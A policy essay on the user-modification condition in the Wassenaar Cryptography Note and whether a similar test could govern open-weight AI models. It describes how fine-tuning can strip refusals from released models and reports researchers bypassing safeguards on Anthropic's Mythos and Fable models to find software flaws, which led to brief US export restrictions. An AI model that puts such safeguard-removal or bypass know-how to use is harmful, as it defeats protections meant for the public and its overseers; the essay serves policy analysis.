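# The user-modification test in mass-market encryption decontrol, and whether model weights could meet one like it

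## The Cryptography Note and open model weights

The Cryptography Note is a passage in the international lists of goods, software and technology that need a government licence for export. It takes ordinary retail encryption products, such as a messaging app or a laptop with an encrypted disk, off those lists if they meet four conditions. Two of these are that the user cannot easily change the cryptography and can install the product without much help from the supplier. Consumer products can therefore cross most borders without a licence, while encryption that customers can redesign themselves stays on the lists.

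A similar problem has arisen with artificial intelligence. Several developers publish the complete numerical contents of their models, the weights, so that anybody can download, run and alter them. The developers usually train the models to refuse dangerous requests before release, but a modest amount of further training by users is often enough to undo the refusals. A government that wanted harmless models to circulate but not dangerous ones might look for a condition like the one for encryption, and decontrol a model only if its users cannot easily remove the safeguards. Whether that could work depends first on what the encryption rule is, and the rule has more parts than its short wording suggests.

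### Control lists and national law

An export control list describes items by their technical characteristics. Each entry has a code. In 5A002, for example, 5 is the category for telecommunications and information security, and A means equipment (D means software and E means technology). An exporter whose product fits an entry must get a licence from the national authority before shipping it. Notes can narrow a single entry or a whole category. Decontrolling an item means releasing it from an entry, so that entry no longer requires a licence for it.

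Much of the export-control text for civilian technology with military uses comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that includes the United States, Russia, Japan, India and every EU member except Cyprus. Its members agree the wording of its lists by consensus, and each then writes it into its own law. The group issues no licences, and its lists don't bind exporters directly. According to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026), the European Commission replaces the annex to the EU's dual-use regulation by a delegated act, the Parliament and the Council each have two months to object, and national authorities grant the licences.

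The EU list in force from 15 November 2025 follows the Wassenaar list of 5 December 2024, more than eleven months earlier, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page says that the date of entry into effect may vary from state to state. Hong Kong is not a member, but the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's *Part 2—“Information Security”* also contains the Cryptography Note, almost word for word.

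Consensus also lets a single member block a change. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that a Russian veto kept several additions off the Wassenaar list, and that a growing number of states and the EU then adopted the controls on their own. The EU put its additions, including quantum computers and very high-performance chips, in a separate series of entries numbered in the 500s. Anyone seeking an international rule on model weights would face the same choice between a text that all 42 states accept and one that a smaller group adopts alone.

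The current Wassenaar list, as of the end of November 2026, dates from the plenary held in Vienna on 3 and 4 December 2025. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) summarises the plenary's results, and a University of Liège newsletter (2025) gives the list's publication date as 5 December. This edition probably left the Cryptography Note unchanged. The EU list that took effect on 20 November 2026 incorporates the regimes' lists dated between September 2025 and April 2026, and the National Law Review's survey of the resulting changes covers industrial lasers, batteries, converters, underwater cameras and chemical detectors, but not encryption. The Commission classes many of the remaining amendments as editorial, so the Note's wording may have changed slightly, but the survey would probably have mentioned a change to its conditions.

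### What the Note releases, and on what terms

The Note narrows a very broad entry. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), which contains the EU list, controls equipment under 5A002 if it uses cryptography above certain strengths to keep data confidential. For symmetric ciphers, which encrypt and decrypt with the same key, the entry covers keys longer than 56 bits. For public-key methods, the threshold is 512 bits with RSA and 112 bits with elliptic curves, and newer algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers also count. These thresholds are low, since AES, the standard cipher in phones and browsers, has no key shorter than 128 bits. The entry leaves out some uses, such as authentication, digital signatures, copy protection and banking, but most products that keep a user's files or messages secret would fall under it unless something like the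 Note released them.

The entry also covers cryptography that "can be made usable", not only cryptography that "is usable". A product whose encryption is switched off when bought is therefore still covered, unless the encryption can be turned on only through a secure activation step.

Note 3 to Category 5 Part 2, the Cryptography Note, removes an item from this entry and from the matching software entries if all of the following hold:

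- The public can buy it without restriction from retail stock, whether over the counter, by mail, electronically or by telephone.
- "The cryptographic functionality cannot easily be changed by the user" (the modification condition).
- Its maker designed it "for installation by the user without further substantial support by the supplier" (the installation condition).
- The exporter can give the authority details of the item on request, so that the authority can check the other conditions.

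All four conditions must hold, so a program sold in every shop is still controlled if its buyers can easily replace the cipher. The Note does not define "easily" or say how skilled the "user" is assumed to be, and leaves both to national authorities. The Note does not require approval in advance. Exporters decide whether their own products qualify and keep the evidence ready, although a national government may add a filing requirement, as the United States does.

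The Note releases equipment and software that encrypt, but not tools for breaking encryption, which have their own entry (5A004), or the technology for developing encryption products (5E002). A company may therefore sell its encrypted phone freely and still need a licence to send the engineering know-how abroad, unless that know-how is already public.

A further note narrows what counts as retail sale. The item must be of potential interest to a wide range of individuals and businesses, and a buyer must be able to learn its price and main functions without consulting the supplier, though a simple price enquiry does not count as consulting. Authorities may also weigh the quantity, the price, the technical skill the product requires, existing sales channels, typical customers and uses, and any practice by which the supplier excludes buyers. Most of these factors describe the product's market.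 Only technical skill comes close to the modification condition, and here it serves to show who the customers are.

A finished phone may qualify, but its maker also ships spare chips and firmware (the low-level software inside a device), which no shop sells to the public. A separate paragraph of the Note therefore releases hardware components and certain executable software designed for an existing item that already qualifies, if they meet four conditions. Information security must not be the component's primary function. The component must not change the existing item's cryptographic functionality or add to it. Its feature set must be fixed and not tailored to a customer's specification. The authority must be able to obtain details of both the component and the product it goes into. A complete image of the software running on a device does not count as executable software here. The paragraph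 extends the concern behind the modification condition to suppliers, because a part that alters the cryptography does not qualify along with the product it fits.

Elsewhere in the same part of the list, the drafters used the modification condition without the retail one. Small civil base stations for mobile phone networks, with a radio output of at most 0.1 watts and no more than 32 simultaneous users, are free of control if they meet the modification, installation and disclosure conditions. Devices for a connected civil application, such as networked industrial sensors, must use published or commercial cryptographic standards that the user cannot easily change. The condition therefore does not depend on mass sale, and states already apply it to equipment that ordinary consumers never buy. This is relevant to AI models, which many people download but few people buy in shops.

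### How encryption came to have its own note

The Cryptography Note developed from the General Software Note, which the Wassenaar states inherited from Cocom, the Western bloc's Cold War export control committee. The General Software Note releases software that is on unrestricted retail sale and users can install without substantial support. It has no condition on user modification, and there was little reason to want one for a word processor or a spreadsheet. Until 1998, the states that applied the note to encryption released retail encryption software of any key length. The United States did not apply it to encryption, and regulated most encryption software as a munition until the end of 1996 and under special Commerce Department rules afterwards.

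In December 1998 the Wassenaar states excluded encryption from the retail part of the General Software Note and wrote the Cryptography Note to cover it instead. They added the modification condition and a 64-bit limit on symmetric key length. The change tightened controls on software, because retail programs with longer keys now needed a licence, and relaxed them on hardware, which the General Software Note had never covered. The American government had lobbied for the tightening.

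The 64-bit limit was a deliberate compromise that let consumers have encryption strong enough to keep out ordinary snoopers but left intelligence agencies some hope of breaking it. A cipher with an n-bit key has 2ⁿ possible keys, so eight more bits multiply the work of trying them all by 2⁸, or 256. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American civil liberties group, built a machine for less than 250,000 dollars that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. At the same speed, and after trying the same share of the possible keys, it would have found a 64-bit key in about twenty months. A state with a much larger budget could have done it far faster.

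With a ceiling on key length in place, a condition against modification has an obvious purpose. If users could lengthen the key from 64 to 128 bits by changing a setting or swapping a file, an authority that had released a weak product would in effect have released a strong one. The states do not publish their negotiations, so this purpose is inferred from how the conditions fit together. Later events give the inference some support. In December 2000 the states dropped the ceiling but kept the modification condition, and its purpose has been less clear since then. Strong cryptography now qualifies as readily as weak, but the condition still ensures that the encryption a user runs is the encryption whose details the authority can ask to see. Products that let customers install their own choice of cipher remain outside the Note.

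Hong Kong's text seems to preserve a trace of this history. A paragraph containing only the word "Deleted" sits between the installation condition and the disclosure condition, where the 1998 version had the 64-bit ceiling. The text marks later amendments with the number and year of the legal notice. These marks appear beside the factors that authorities may weigh (2013), the paragraph on components (2015) and the test about price information (2021), but the modification condition has no mark of its own.

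| Condition | General Software Note, retail entry | Cryptography Note, 1998 | Cryptography Note, EU list of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted retail sale | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Installation without substantial support | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| User cannot easily change the cryptography | No | Yes | Yes |
| Symmetric key of 64 bits at most | No | Yes | No |
| Details to the authority on request | No | Yes | Yes |
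| Hardware as well as software | No | Yes | Yes |

The General Software Note releases from control both retail software and software "in the public domain", meaning software that its owner has made available without restrictions on further dissemination. The EU list expressly excludes information security software from the retail entry but not from the public-domain entry. Encryption software can therefore qualify for public-domain release, which has no modification condition. Publishing an encryption library's source code remains free of control even though anyone can then rewrite the cipher and compile the result.

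The United States also relaxed its controls, in stages. In January 2000 the Commerce Department allowed companies to export retail encryption products with keys of any length to most of the world after a one-time technical review. In June 2002, following the Wassenaar change of December 2000, it moved mass-market products with keys above 64 bits into a lightly controlled class, now 5A992.c for equipment and 5D992.c for software. Items in this class need no licence for most destinations, but they remain under anti-terrorism controls, so a sale to a country such as Iran or North Korea generally requires one. The Commerce Department must formally classify some products before they can use the lighter class, while exporters may classify others themselves. An item that meets the conditions leaves the encryption entry altogether in the EU, but in the United States it moves to a less strict entry,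 so the modification condition there helps to determine which of two levels of control applies.

### Weights, safety training and fine-tuning

The existing control lists barely cover AI models. The EU's computer category has no entry for trained models. Its entry for "neural computers" covers hardware that can adjust the weights of connections between components, not a file of weights on a disk. Because the Cryptography Note releases items from control, a weights version would need a companion entry that first places some models under control.

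A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible word, or piece of a word, is to come next. Most of the computation is multiplication by a fixed set of numbers, called weights. The weights and the model's architecture (the order in which the multiplications happen) together determine what the model does. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and alter.

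Nobody writes the weights by hand. A developer starts with random numbers, lets the model predict a great quantity of text, and measures how wrong the predictions are. Call this measure the loss, L, and the whole set of weights θ. The training program then adjusts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here ∇L(θ) is the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how much the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly, and η is a small number that sets the step size. Repeating this step many times on vast amounts of text produces a model that can write, translate, program and answer chemistry questions.

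Such a model does not reliably refuse any request. Safety training is a later round of training in which the developer teaches it to refuse harmful requests, for instance by raising the probability of a refusal where a request is dangerous. This round uses the same arithmetic as before, with new examples and a new measure of error. The result is a single file of numbers in which no separate part does the refusing, so an examiner cannot point to a component like the cipher module in an encryption product. Safety training also does not reliably erase what the model learned earlier. A model may refuse to explain how to make a toxin and still contain much of the knowledge. A hazardous capability, meaning something a model can do that a regulator wants to withhold, can therefore be present whether or not the model currently refuses.

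Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a comparatively small amount of data. A hospital may fine-tune an open-weight model on its own style of clinical notes, or a software firm on its own code. This ability is one of the main reasons to choose an open-weight model over one that its developer runs behind a website. Fine-tuning is also a way of tampering, which means changing a released model's weights or internal computation to remove a safeguard. A user who adapts a model to hospital notes and a user who makes it stop refusing requests rely on the same kind of access to its weights. Researchers have measured how much data, money and skill it takes to remove safeguards, and for most released models the amounts have been small.

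An authority can examine a retail encryption product such as a messaging app, find which cipher it uses, and expect the copy on a customer's phone to use the same one a year later. Customers change their passwords, their contacts and perhaps a few settings, but they generally don't rewrite the program. An expert could, which is why the condition is that users cannot *easily* change the cryptography. Updates come from a supplier whom the authority can question.

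With an open-weight model, that expectation can fail on the first day. After the developer tests and publishes a model that refuses harmful requests, a user can download it, alter it on rented computers, and run a version the developer never tested. The developer usually does not learn of the change and cannot recall the copy. Open-weight models are also partly meant to be modified, whereas hardly anyone buys a messaging app to replace its cipher. An assessment of the published file shows how the model behaves on release, but a regulator worried about biological weapons needs to know how it will behave after someone has modified it.

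The parallel with mass-market encryption is itself open to objection, because an open-weight model on a public website resembles a published encryption library more than a product on a shop shelf. Published libraries are decontrolled through the public-domain route, which has no modification test. Anyone who proposes a modification condition for weights is treating them as retail goods and has to justify setting that route aside. One justification is that published weights may give away more than published source code. An encryption library contains methods that textbooks also describe, whereas a capable model may give its user a skill that no textbook could have taught. If the safeguard on that skill is easy to remove, publishing the model with the safeguard is close to publishing it without. The argument depends on how much the model adds to what a determined person could already do and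 how easily the safeguard can be removed, and both may vary between models.

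## How authorities decide whether a user can easily change the cryptography

The Note leaves the meaning of "easily" to national authorities, so exporters depend on what their own governments have published about the modification condition. The United Kingdom, Canada, Singapore and the United States have each issued guidance, forms or rules that show how officials read it. Officials in all four countries look at what kinds of change a product allows, not at the hours, money or skill a change would take, and their readings mostly agree.

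### Choosing an option and changing the design

The fullest account is the UK licensing authority's *Notice to exporters 2018/07* (2018), which explains how companies can assess their own products but has no legal force. A product normally meets the condition if its user cannot modify the cryptography at all, can only choose from a preset list of algorithms and key sizes, or can only turn the cryptography on and off. It normally fails if the user can edit, add or remove algorithms, for example by changing the source code or passing the encryption to a separate device.

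A user who picks a 256-bit key from a menu instead of a 128-bit key has changed the cryptography in the ordinary sense of the word. British officials accept this kind of change, probably because the supplier built both options and an authority can ask about both before the product is exported. But neither the supplier nor the authority has seen a cipher that the user writes or imports.

Singapore applies nearly the same test. Singapore Customs' *Product Questionnaire* (2025) asks exporters whether the user can easily change the cryptographic functionality "from what is specified in the manufacturer's specification". A note adds that letting the user select a key length does not count as an easy change. The test is easy to apply because officials can largely answer the question from documents. However, a product whose specification allowed users to load any cipher they liked would pass under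 the literal wording. An official would presumably reject such a product, but the form doesn't give a ground for doing so. The same problem would arise if a model developer advertised that customers could fine-tune its weights.

Canada's reading looks stricter than Britain's. According to Global Affairs Canada's *Export permits for cryptographic items*, switching encryption on or off is not normally a change, but a product normally fails if the user can adjust the algorithm, for example through a graphical interface. A menu of ciphers is a graphical interface, so on a literal reading Canada would reject some products that Britain accepts. But the guidance also lists the home wireless router as something that may qualify, and routers commonly let their owners choose among several security modes, so Canadian officials may mean something more than picking from a short list. Current practice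 may also differ, since the guidance dates from when Wassenaar had 40 members, and it now has 42.

The guidance leaves unclear how skilled the user is supposed to be. When British officials discuss installation, they describe the user as an ordinary member of the public. Yet both British and Canadian officials regard source code as easy to change, even though few members of the public could rewrite a cipher and compile the result into a working program. They seem to judge the form in which the supplier delivers the product, and source code is a form made for editing. On that reading, a model developer would gain little by pointing out that few people know how to fine-tune a model, because recipients can also edit a file of weights with ordinary tools.

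### The American tiers and the open interface

The United States uses the wording of the modification condition twice, once to release products and once to restrict them. Most American encryption exports rely on a standing permission called License Exception ENC. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, sets out the exception in *§ 740.17 Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)*. Under the February 2025 version, companies can export most products immediately and list them in a yearly report. A stricter tier covers, among other things, items whose cryptography was built by the supplier to a customer's specification or "can be easily changed by the user".

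For a product in the stricter tier, the supplier must file a classification request with technical details and wait 30 days before shipping to customers outside a list of allied countries. It must also report its sales twice a year. Outside those countries, the exception covers changeable products only for non-government customers, so a sale to a foreign ministry would need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Flowchart 2* shows that products in this tier cannot receive mass-market treatment, even if shops sell them widely.

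American rules also have a separate concept, the open cryptographic interface, which the US government's *Encryption Policy Questions and Answers* (2000) describes as one that lets customers or other parties insert their own algorithms or key exchange methods without the manufacturer's help. The trade called a product with such an interface "crypto-with-a-hole". An interface is closed if the manufacturer restricts access to the cryptography, and the document lists digital signatures and static binding as two common ways to do this. With digital signatures, the product accepts a module only if it carries a code that only the manufacturer can produce. With static binding, the manufacturer builds the cipher into the program itself, so there is no separate module to replace.

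A product with interchangeable ciphers can therefore still have a closed interface, as long as each new cipher needs the manufacturer's approval. The American test here depends on who controls the change, while the British notice depends on whether a change is possible.

Rules on open interfaces have loosened since the 1990s but remain strict. In October 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration (2000), as the Commerce agency was then called, revised them so that companies could use the exception to export products with open interfaces to the fifteen EU states of the time and eight other countries. The current exception still covers these products only for customers in listed allied countries, whereas other products with changeable cryptography can go to private customers almost anywhere. Open interfaces probably worry the American authorities more because they let a buyer put a cipher the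 authorities have never seen into a finished, supported product.

The Bureau of Industry and Security learns whether users can change a product's cryptography mainly by asking applicants. Its technical questionnaire, *Supplement No. 6 to Part 742*, requires them to state how they wrote the product "to preclude user modification of the encryption algorithms, key management and key space". Key management is how a product creates and stores its keys, and the key space is the set of keys it can use. The American question therefore covers more than the choice of cipher, and an applicant whose program kept its cipher but let users weaken the way it generates keys would have to explain that too.

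The 2003 version of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 6 to part 742* required suppliers of software in Java byte code to describe how they protected it against decompilation and misuse. Java programs usually ship as byte code, which common tools can turn back into something close to source code, and suppliers sometimes scramble it to make the result hard to read. The current questionnaire asks only which compilers or interpreters the supplier used.

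Many exporters never fill in the questionnaire. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption FAQs* (2017) explain that companies don't have to submit it for products they may classify themselves, although the Bureau can ask for the information later. So for most retail products, the supplier alone decides whether users can easily change the cryptography.

| What the user can do | United Kingdom | Canada | Singapore | United States |
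|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch encryption on or off | Passes | Normally passes | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Choose a key length offered by the supplier | Passes | Not addressed | Passes | Not addressed |
| Choose an algorithm from a preset list | Passes | Unclear | Probably passes | Not addressed |
| Edit the cipher in source code | Normally fails | Normally fails | Probably fails | Stricter tier, unless the code is public |
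| Insert a cipher of their own | Normally fails | Normally fails | Probably fails | Stricter tier, with fewer permitted destinations |

### Chips, libraries and spare parts

Manufacturers build some encryption products into other products. A chip may contain circuits that speed up a cipher, and a library is a collection of routines that other programs call to encrypt data. Developers can use a library in new ways without modifying it, because it is made for other programs to call.

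American rules require a company to file a classification request before it exports chips, programmable logic devices, cryptographic libraries, development kits or toolkits under the exception, unless the item meets the mass-market conditions. The questionnaire includes extra questions about such components, including whether they have a general programming interface and whether their function is constrained. A general interface would let another developer use the component for almost any encryption task, while a constrained component might only protect the video stream in a particular camera, for example.

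The controls used to cover mass-market components as well. *Mass Market (742.15)*, a US chart from about 2013, shows a 30-day wait for classification of chips, libraries and toolkits, even those that met every condition of the Cryptography Note. The regulation now requires this only for components outside the mass market, a change that probably dates from March 2021, when the Bureau of Industry and Security amended the exception. The bureau's guidance, *Mass market (Section 740.17)*, still lists chips and software development kits among the mass-market items that need formal classification, but only the regulation has legal force.

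The Note's separate paragraph on components (the component rule) can release spare parts for retail products from control. British officials give the example of a wifi chip for an existing tablet. The chip encrypts its radio link, but its main function is communication. A co-processor for accelerating cryptography does not qualify, because its main function is information security. A chip with built-in tamper defence does not qualify either, even though it would help a product meet the modification condition by making the product harder to modify.

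Under the American reading of the rule, the part must be the same component that the factory installs, or an aftermarket replacement with the same form, fit and function. Britain may also apply the rule to a part for the next model in a product family, if the exporter can supply enough detail about that model. British officials expect an upgraded part to have the same cryptographic functionality as the old one. If the part changes the cryptography, the exporter has to assess the whole product again.

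### Five products

A smartphone passes easily, and British officials name it among the items that the Note commonly releases. Its owner can still install a messaging app with a cipher that the phone's maker did not supply. The phone can therefore pass only if "the cryptographic functionality" means the functions that come with it, not everything its owner could make it do with other software. The app is a separate item, which its own supplier must classify.

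The same reasoning can count against a company that alters phones or computers before export. Canadian officials warn that a mass-market computer can lose its release once an exporter loads it with encryption software for a specific function, because they then regard the combination as a new product. Some customised phones have their own release, such as handsets adapted for a particular civil industry. Under Singapore's form, the phone may use only published or commercial cryptographic standards, it must meet the modification and installation conditions, and the customisation must not change the cryptography. An exporter who meets these terms can still change much else about the phone.

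Home routers are also on the British list of commonly released items. The supplier's settings usually let the owner switch off the wireless encryption or choose another mode. Some owners replace the router's entire software with a free alternative, which may offer ciphers that the original lacked. None of the four governments addresses this in its guidance. Since officials release home routers as a class, they probably judge them by the supplier's settings and disregard replacement software.

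**A compiled encryption library** might well pass the modification condition, because compiling turns the source code into machine instructions, and a user cannot easily edit a cipher in that form. The obstacles are mostly other conditions. British officials generally exclude products of interest only to specialists, and mainly programmers want an encryption library. The component rule doesn't help, because encryption is the library's primary function. Canadian officials would probably reject the library, along with accelerator chips, as an item used to produce other items. The American exporter files a classification request unless the library qualifies as a mass-market item. If the library lets a programmer plug in a new cipher, it may count as an open interface and go into the stricter tier.

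The same library supplied as source code normally fails the condition in Britain and Canada. In the United States, source code that the supplier keeps private falls in the stricter tier, and according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *When a license is required*, selling it to government customers outside the allied countries requires a licence. Different rules apply if the supplier publishes the code.

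**A product that hands its encryption to an external module** may contain no cipher of its own. A bank's server, for example, might send data to a hardware security module, a protected device that holds the keys and does the encrypting. British officials normally fail such a product because the user can move the cryptographic work outside it. The supplier cannot avoid control by arguing that the product contains no cryptography. Canadian officials told one consultant that data storage programs were controlled even though they called the operating system's encryption routines. The American approach depends more on how the product connects to the module. The interface is closed if the product accepts only modules signed by the manufacturer.

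These cases show that officials apply the condition to the product as the supplier delivers it, including any means the supplier provides for changing its cryptography. A phone passes even though its owner can install any cipher, while a server with a documented interface for outside cryptography fails.

### Reprogramming and activation

Other entries on the control lists also depend on what a user can change. The EU list's release for smart cards requires that the card's cryptographic capability "cannot be reprogrammed for any other use", and Singapore's form includes the corresponding question. This requirement omits the word "easily". A bank card has a single narrow function, and its issuer can lock it far more thoroughly than a phone maker can lock a phone. Sensors for connected civil equipment can qualify for release if their encryption protects only measurements such as temperature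 or pressure, which Singapore's form defines as data the device's user cannot change.

In some entries, a user's ability to change an item brings it under control. The *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) covers certain radios if they have "user programmable spreading codes". A spreading code is the pattern a radio uses to spread its signal over a wide band, which makes the signal harder to intercept or jam. A radio whose users can set their own patterns is more useful to an army than one with a fixed pattern. The entry excludes radios with an output power of one watt or less.

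The same British list defines "user-accessible programmability", a term in its definition of a robot, in a way that closely matches the officials' reading of the modification condition. The term means a facility that lets a user insert, modify or replace programs. It expressly excludes physical rewiring and the setting of function controls, including the entry of parameters. A factory worker who types in a speed has not programmed the robot, just as a router owner who picks a security mode has not changed the cryptography. Export control already distinguished setting a machine from reprogramming it, and the cryptography guidance seems to draw on the same idea.

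Cryptographic activation is a stronger safeguard than any of these because the manufacturer controls it. Some products ship with their encryption disabled, and the buyer pays for a code or certificate that turns it on. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Cryptographic Activation* defines the technique as a mechanism that the manufacturer implements and binds uniquely to one copy of the product, or to one customer for several copies. Its examples are digitally signed certificates and licence keys based on serial numbers. The product stays outside the main encryption entry until someone activates its encryption.

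In 2000 the United States kept products with "dormant cryptography" under encryption controls even though their buyers could not yet use it. Part of the control has since moved from the product to whatever unlocks it. A government can let the locked product circulate because unlocking it still depends on a supplier the government can regulate. Singapore's form, for example, includes a question on whether an item is a token designed to turn an uncontrolled product into a controlled one, and American companies must file a classification request for some activation components before exporting them.

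The modification condition is much less strict than the requirement for activation. A phone maker need not show that the phone would withstand an expert, and the owner doesn't need a certificate to do something new with it. Activation needs a secure mechanism because an insecure one would let every buyer turn on the full encryption, whereas changing the cryptography on one phone affects only that phone. With a weights file, the effect could spread further, since one person who removes a safeguard can publish the altered copy for everyone else.

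### Source code that anyone may copy

The guidance treats source code as the easiest form to change, but source code is also one of the easiest forms for exporters to free from control altogether. Once they publish the code, it falls under the public-domain release, which has no modification condition. British officials therefore note that open-source encryption libraries are often decontrolled in their own right.

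In 2000 the United States reached a similar result through a licence exception for publicly available source code, on condition that the government received written notice by the time of export. US officials accepted that code could be publicly available without being posted online, for example if its author handed it out at an open session of an international standards body. They also held that posting encryption code online could count as an export.

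British, Canadian and American officials assess a product on its own, even if all of its cryptography comes from a free library such as OpenSSL. A company that sells a configurable encryption server built on that library must classify the server and may need a licence, but a programmer in another country can download the library and build the same server without asking for permission.

American rules are also stricter for finished programs than for source code. Free, ready-to-run mass-market encryption software remains subject to the export regulations, even after it is published, until its supplier has completed any classification or self-classification that applies.

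The public-domain release probably rests on a practical judgment that once anyone may copy a piece of code, refusing a licence to one exporter does not keep it from anyone. The code's value for science and security testing also supports the release, since outsiders can check published cryptography for mistakes. Modifiable encryption circulates freely, and the modification condition never decided whether the public could get it.

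### What the condition is for

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption Export Controls* (2010) explains that the United States controls encryption because people abroad can use it to keep information secret and so harm law enforcement, foreign policy and national security. Canadian officials give much the same reason for their controls. But neither government explains in these documents why it should matter whether a user can change the cipher, and the British and Singaporean guidance gives no reason either. The purpose of the modification condition has to be inferred from how authorities behave.

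The condition that users cannot easily change the cryptography may be meant to ensure that the product in use matches the one the authority could assess. Several rules are consistent with this explanation. In the United States, a supplier whose product needs formal classification must file a new request if it changes the product's cryptographic algorithms. British officials ask exporters for a fresh assessment when a product's cryptography changes. Canada normally lets a new consumer product qualify before it goes on sale, but only after the supplier has finalized the design of its cryptography.

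Under American rules in 2000, a company could lengthen the keys of a product that had already passed review, for instance from 56 to 168 bits, by sending the government a letter. The provision allowed no other change to the encryption. By then the government had largely stopped trying to limit the strength of retail cryptography, but it still wanted to know what the cryptography was.

The choice of reviewers suggests the same thing. American classification requests also go to a coordinator at Fort Meade, Maryland, where the National Security Agency has its headquarters, and Canada administers its controls together with its national cryptologic agency. These agencies intercept foreign communications, so accurate information about widely sold encryption is useful to them even if they cannot break it. That interest would explain why the Note pairs a condition against modification with a duty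 to supply details on request. However, no government gives this reason in its guidance, and it does not fit the rules perfectly. The American rules let suppliers patch and update encryption software components without a new classification, so officials accept some changes to the version they reviewed.

The other explanation is that the condition stops retail products from becoming parts for other people's encryption systems. Officials have worried about this. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 5 to Part 742* (2003) contained a checklist covering whether another product could easily use an encryption component, or whether the end user could access the component or pass it on for cryptographic use. Singapore and Britain both consider whether a component adds cryptographic functions to the product it goes into, and Canada names accelerator chips as items that would probably not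 qualify. The idea that the modification condition exists to address this worry is still an inference, though a reasonable one, because a product whose buyers can replace its cipher is close to being a toolkit for building encryption systems.

The worry that people would use retail products as building blocks appears to have weakened. The United States no longer requires formal classification for mass-market chips and libraries, and published code gives any competent programmer better parts than a dismantled retail product would. The test's more convincing purpose today is to keep officials' information about the market accurate. Exporters mostly apply the test themselves, on paper, without measuring how hard a change would be. That is good enough for this purpose, because a few expert users who alter their own phones hardly affect the accuracy of the information. The test would be a poor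 way to keep a capability from those experts, and the encryption rules do not seem to rely on it for that.

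## What a model's controlled functionality would be

The modification condition protects "the cryptographic functionality", a term that the rest of the control list makes precise. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) defines cryptography as transforming data with a secret parameter, such as a key, to hide the data's content or to prevent unauthorised use or undetected changes. Fixed file compression, which accepts no outside parameters and which the user cannot modify, doesn't count. Under a general note, exporters must consider an encryption function even when it is a small part of a larger product. An official examining a phone or a spreadsheet program therefore knows what to look for.

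A version of the test for AI models would have to replace "cryptographic" in "the cryptographic functionality cannot easily be changed by the user", and no other word fits as well, because a language model does thousands of things with the same weights. The drafters could name the refusals that safety training adds, the hazardous capability those refusals are meant to block, or the model's capacity to acquire such a capability through further training.

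The choice matters because models that seem identical on release can have very different underlying capabilities. Suppose an evaluator asks three hypothetical models 100 questions whose answers would help someone make a biological weapon, and counts the useful answers.

| Invented model | As released | After a user removes the refusals | After a user also trains it on specialist material |
|---|---|---|---|
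| Learned the subject, then learned to refuse | 2 | 60 | 70 |
| Never learned the subject, but could | 2 | 2 | 50 |
| Too small to learn it | 2 | 2 | 5 |

### Refusals

If the controlled functionality is the model's refusals, a user changes it by making the model answer requests it used to decline. This version of the test is the easiest to apply because an evaluator can count refusals before and after an alteration without knowing any biology. Refusals also resemble a cipher in that the developer added them on purpose.

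But a refusal test measures the wrong thing. If refusals are easy to remove, all three invented models fail, although the user gains something only from the first. A model released with no safety training has no refusals to change, so on a literal reading it passes. Encryption doesn't have this problem, because a product without cryptography falls outside the entry and is harmless from the regulator's point of view, whereas a model without refusals may be dangerous. The drafters would have to require the model to refuse certain requests in the first place, and then list them.

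Refusals are also less definite than a cipher. AES turns the same message and key into the same output on every device, while a model may refuse one wording of a request and answer another. A user can therefore get past the refusals without changing the model. Reports of a similar bypass led to the first American export restrictions on particular commercial models. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to obtain a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving any foreign person access to them. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, published on Mondaq, officials had heard that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use their full ability to find unknown software flaws and write code that exploits them.

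The weights were on the company's own servers, so the researchers had presumably not altered them. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, says that according to Anthropic the same bypass affected models that had been on the market for months. Commerce exempted some trusted users of Mythos on 26 June and had lifted the restrictions on both models by 30 June, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. A condition against changing the refusals would not have covered the bypass, because the researchers got around the refusals without changing them.

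### Hazardous capability

The officials in that case seem to have cared about what the model could do once the safeguards failed. Mayer Brown's lawyers offer a narrow reading, in which the government wanted to address the models' offensive capabilities rather than claim authority over AI models in general. They also suggest that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could identify the technical parameters the worrying models share and publish them in 0Y521, a holding category on the American control list, so that developers know where the threshold lies. That would amount to naming a capability as the controlled function.

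However, if the modification condition were applied literally to a capability, it would decontrol a model whose refusals anyone can remove. Removing the refusals from the first hypothetical model does not change what it has learned. It could have produced 60 useful answers before the alteration, and it still can.

The drafters could repair this in two ways. They could count only what the model does for a user who simply asks, so that removing the refusals raises the capability from 2 to 60. The condition would then cover refusals only where they block a dangerous capability, and of the three models, only the first would fail because its refusals can be removed. Or they could measure every model with its refusals removed, release only models that score below a ceiling, and use the modification condition to stop users from raising the score above it. The second design resembles the Cryptography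 Note of 1998, which combined a 64-bit limit on key length with the condition against modification.

Either repair needs a harder measurement than encryption does. A supplier can look up a key length in its design documents, but an evaluator can only estimate a model's capability by testing it. A low score may mean that the model lacks the skill or that the evaluator failed to elicit it.

### The capacity to learn

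The broadest candidate for the controlled functionality is the model's capacity to acquire a hazardous capability. A user "changes" this capacity, in the sense the drafters would intend, by training the model until it has the capability. On this reading, the second invented model also fails, because specialist training raises its score from 2 to 50. Only the model too small to learn the subject passes.

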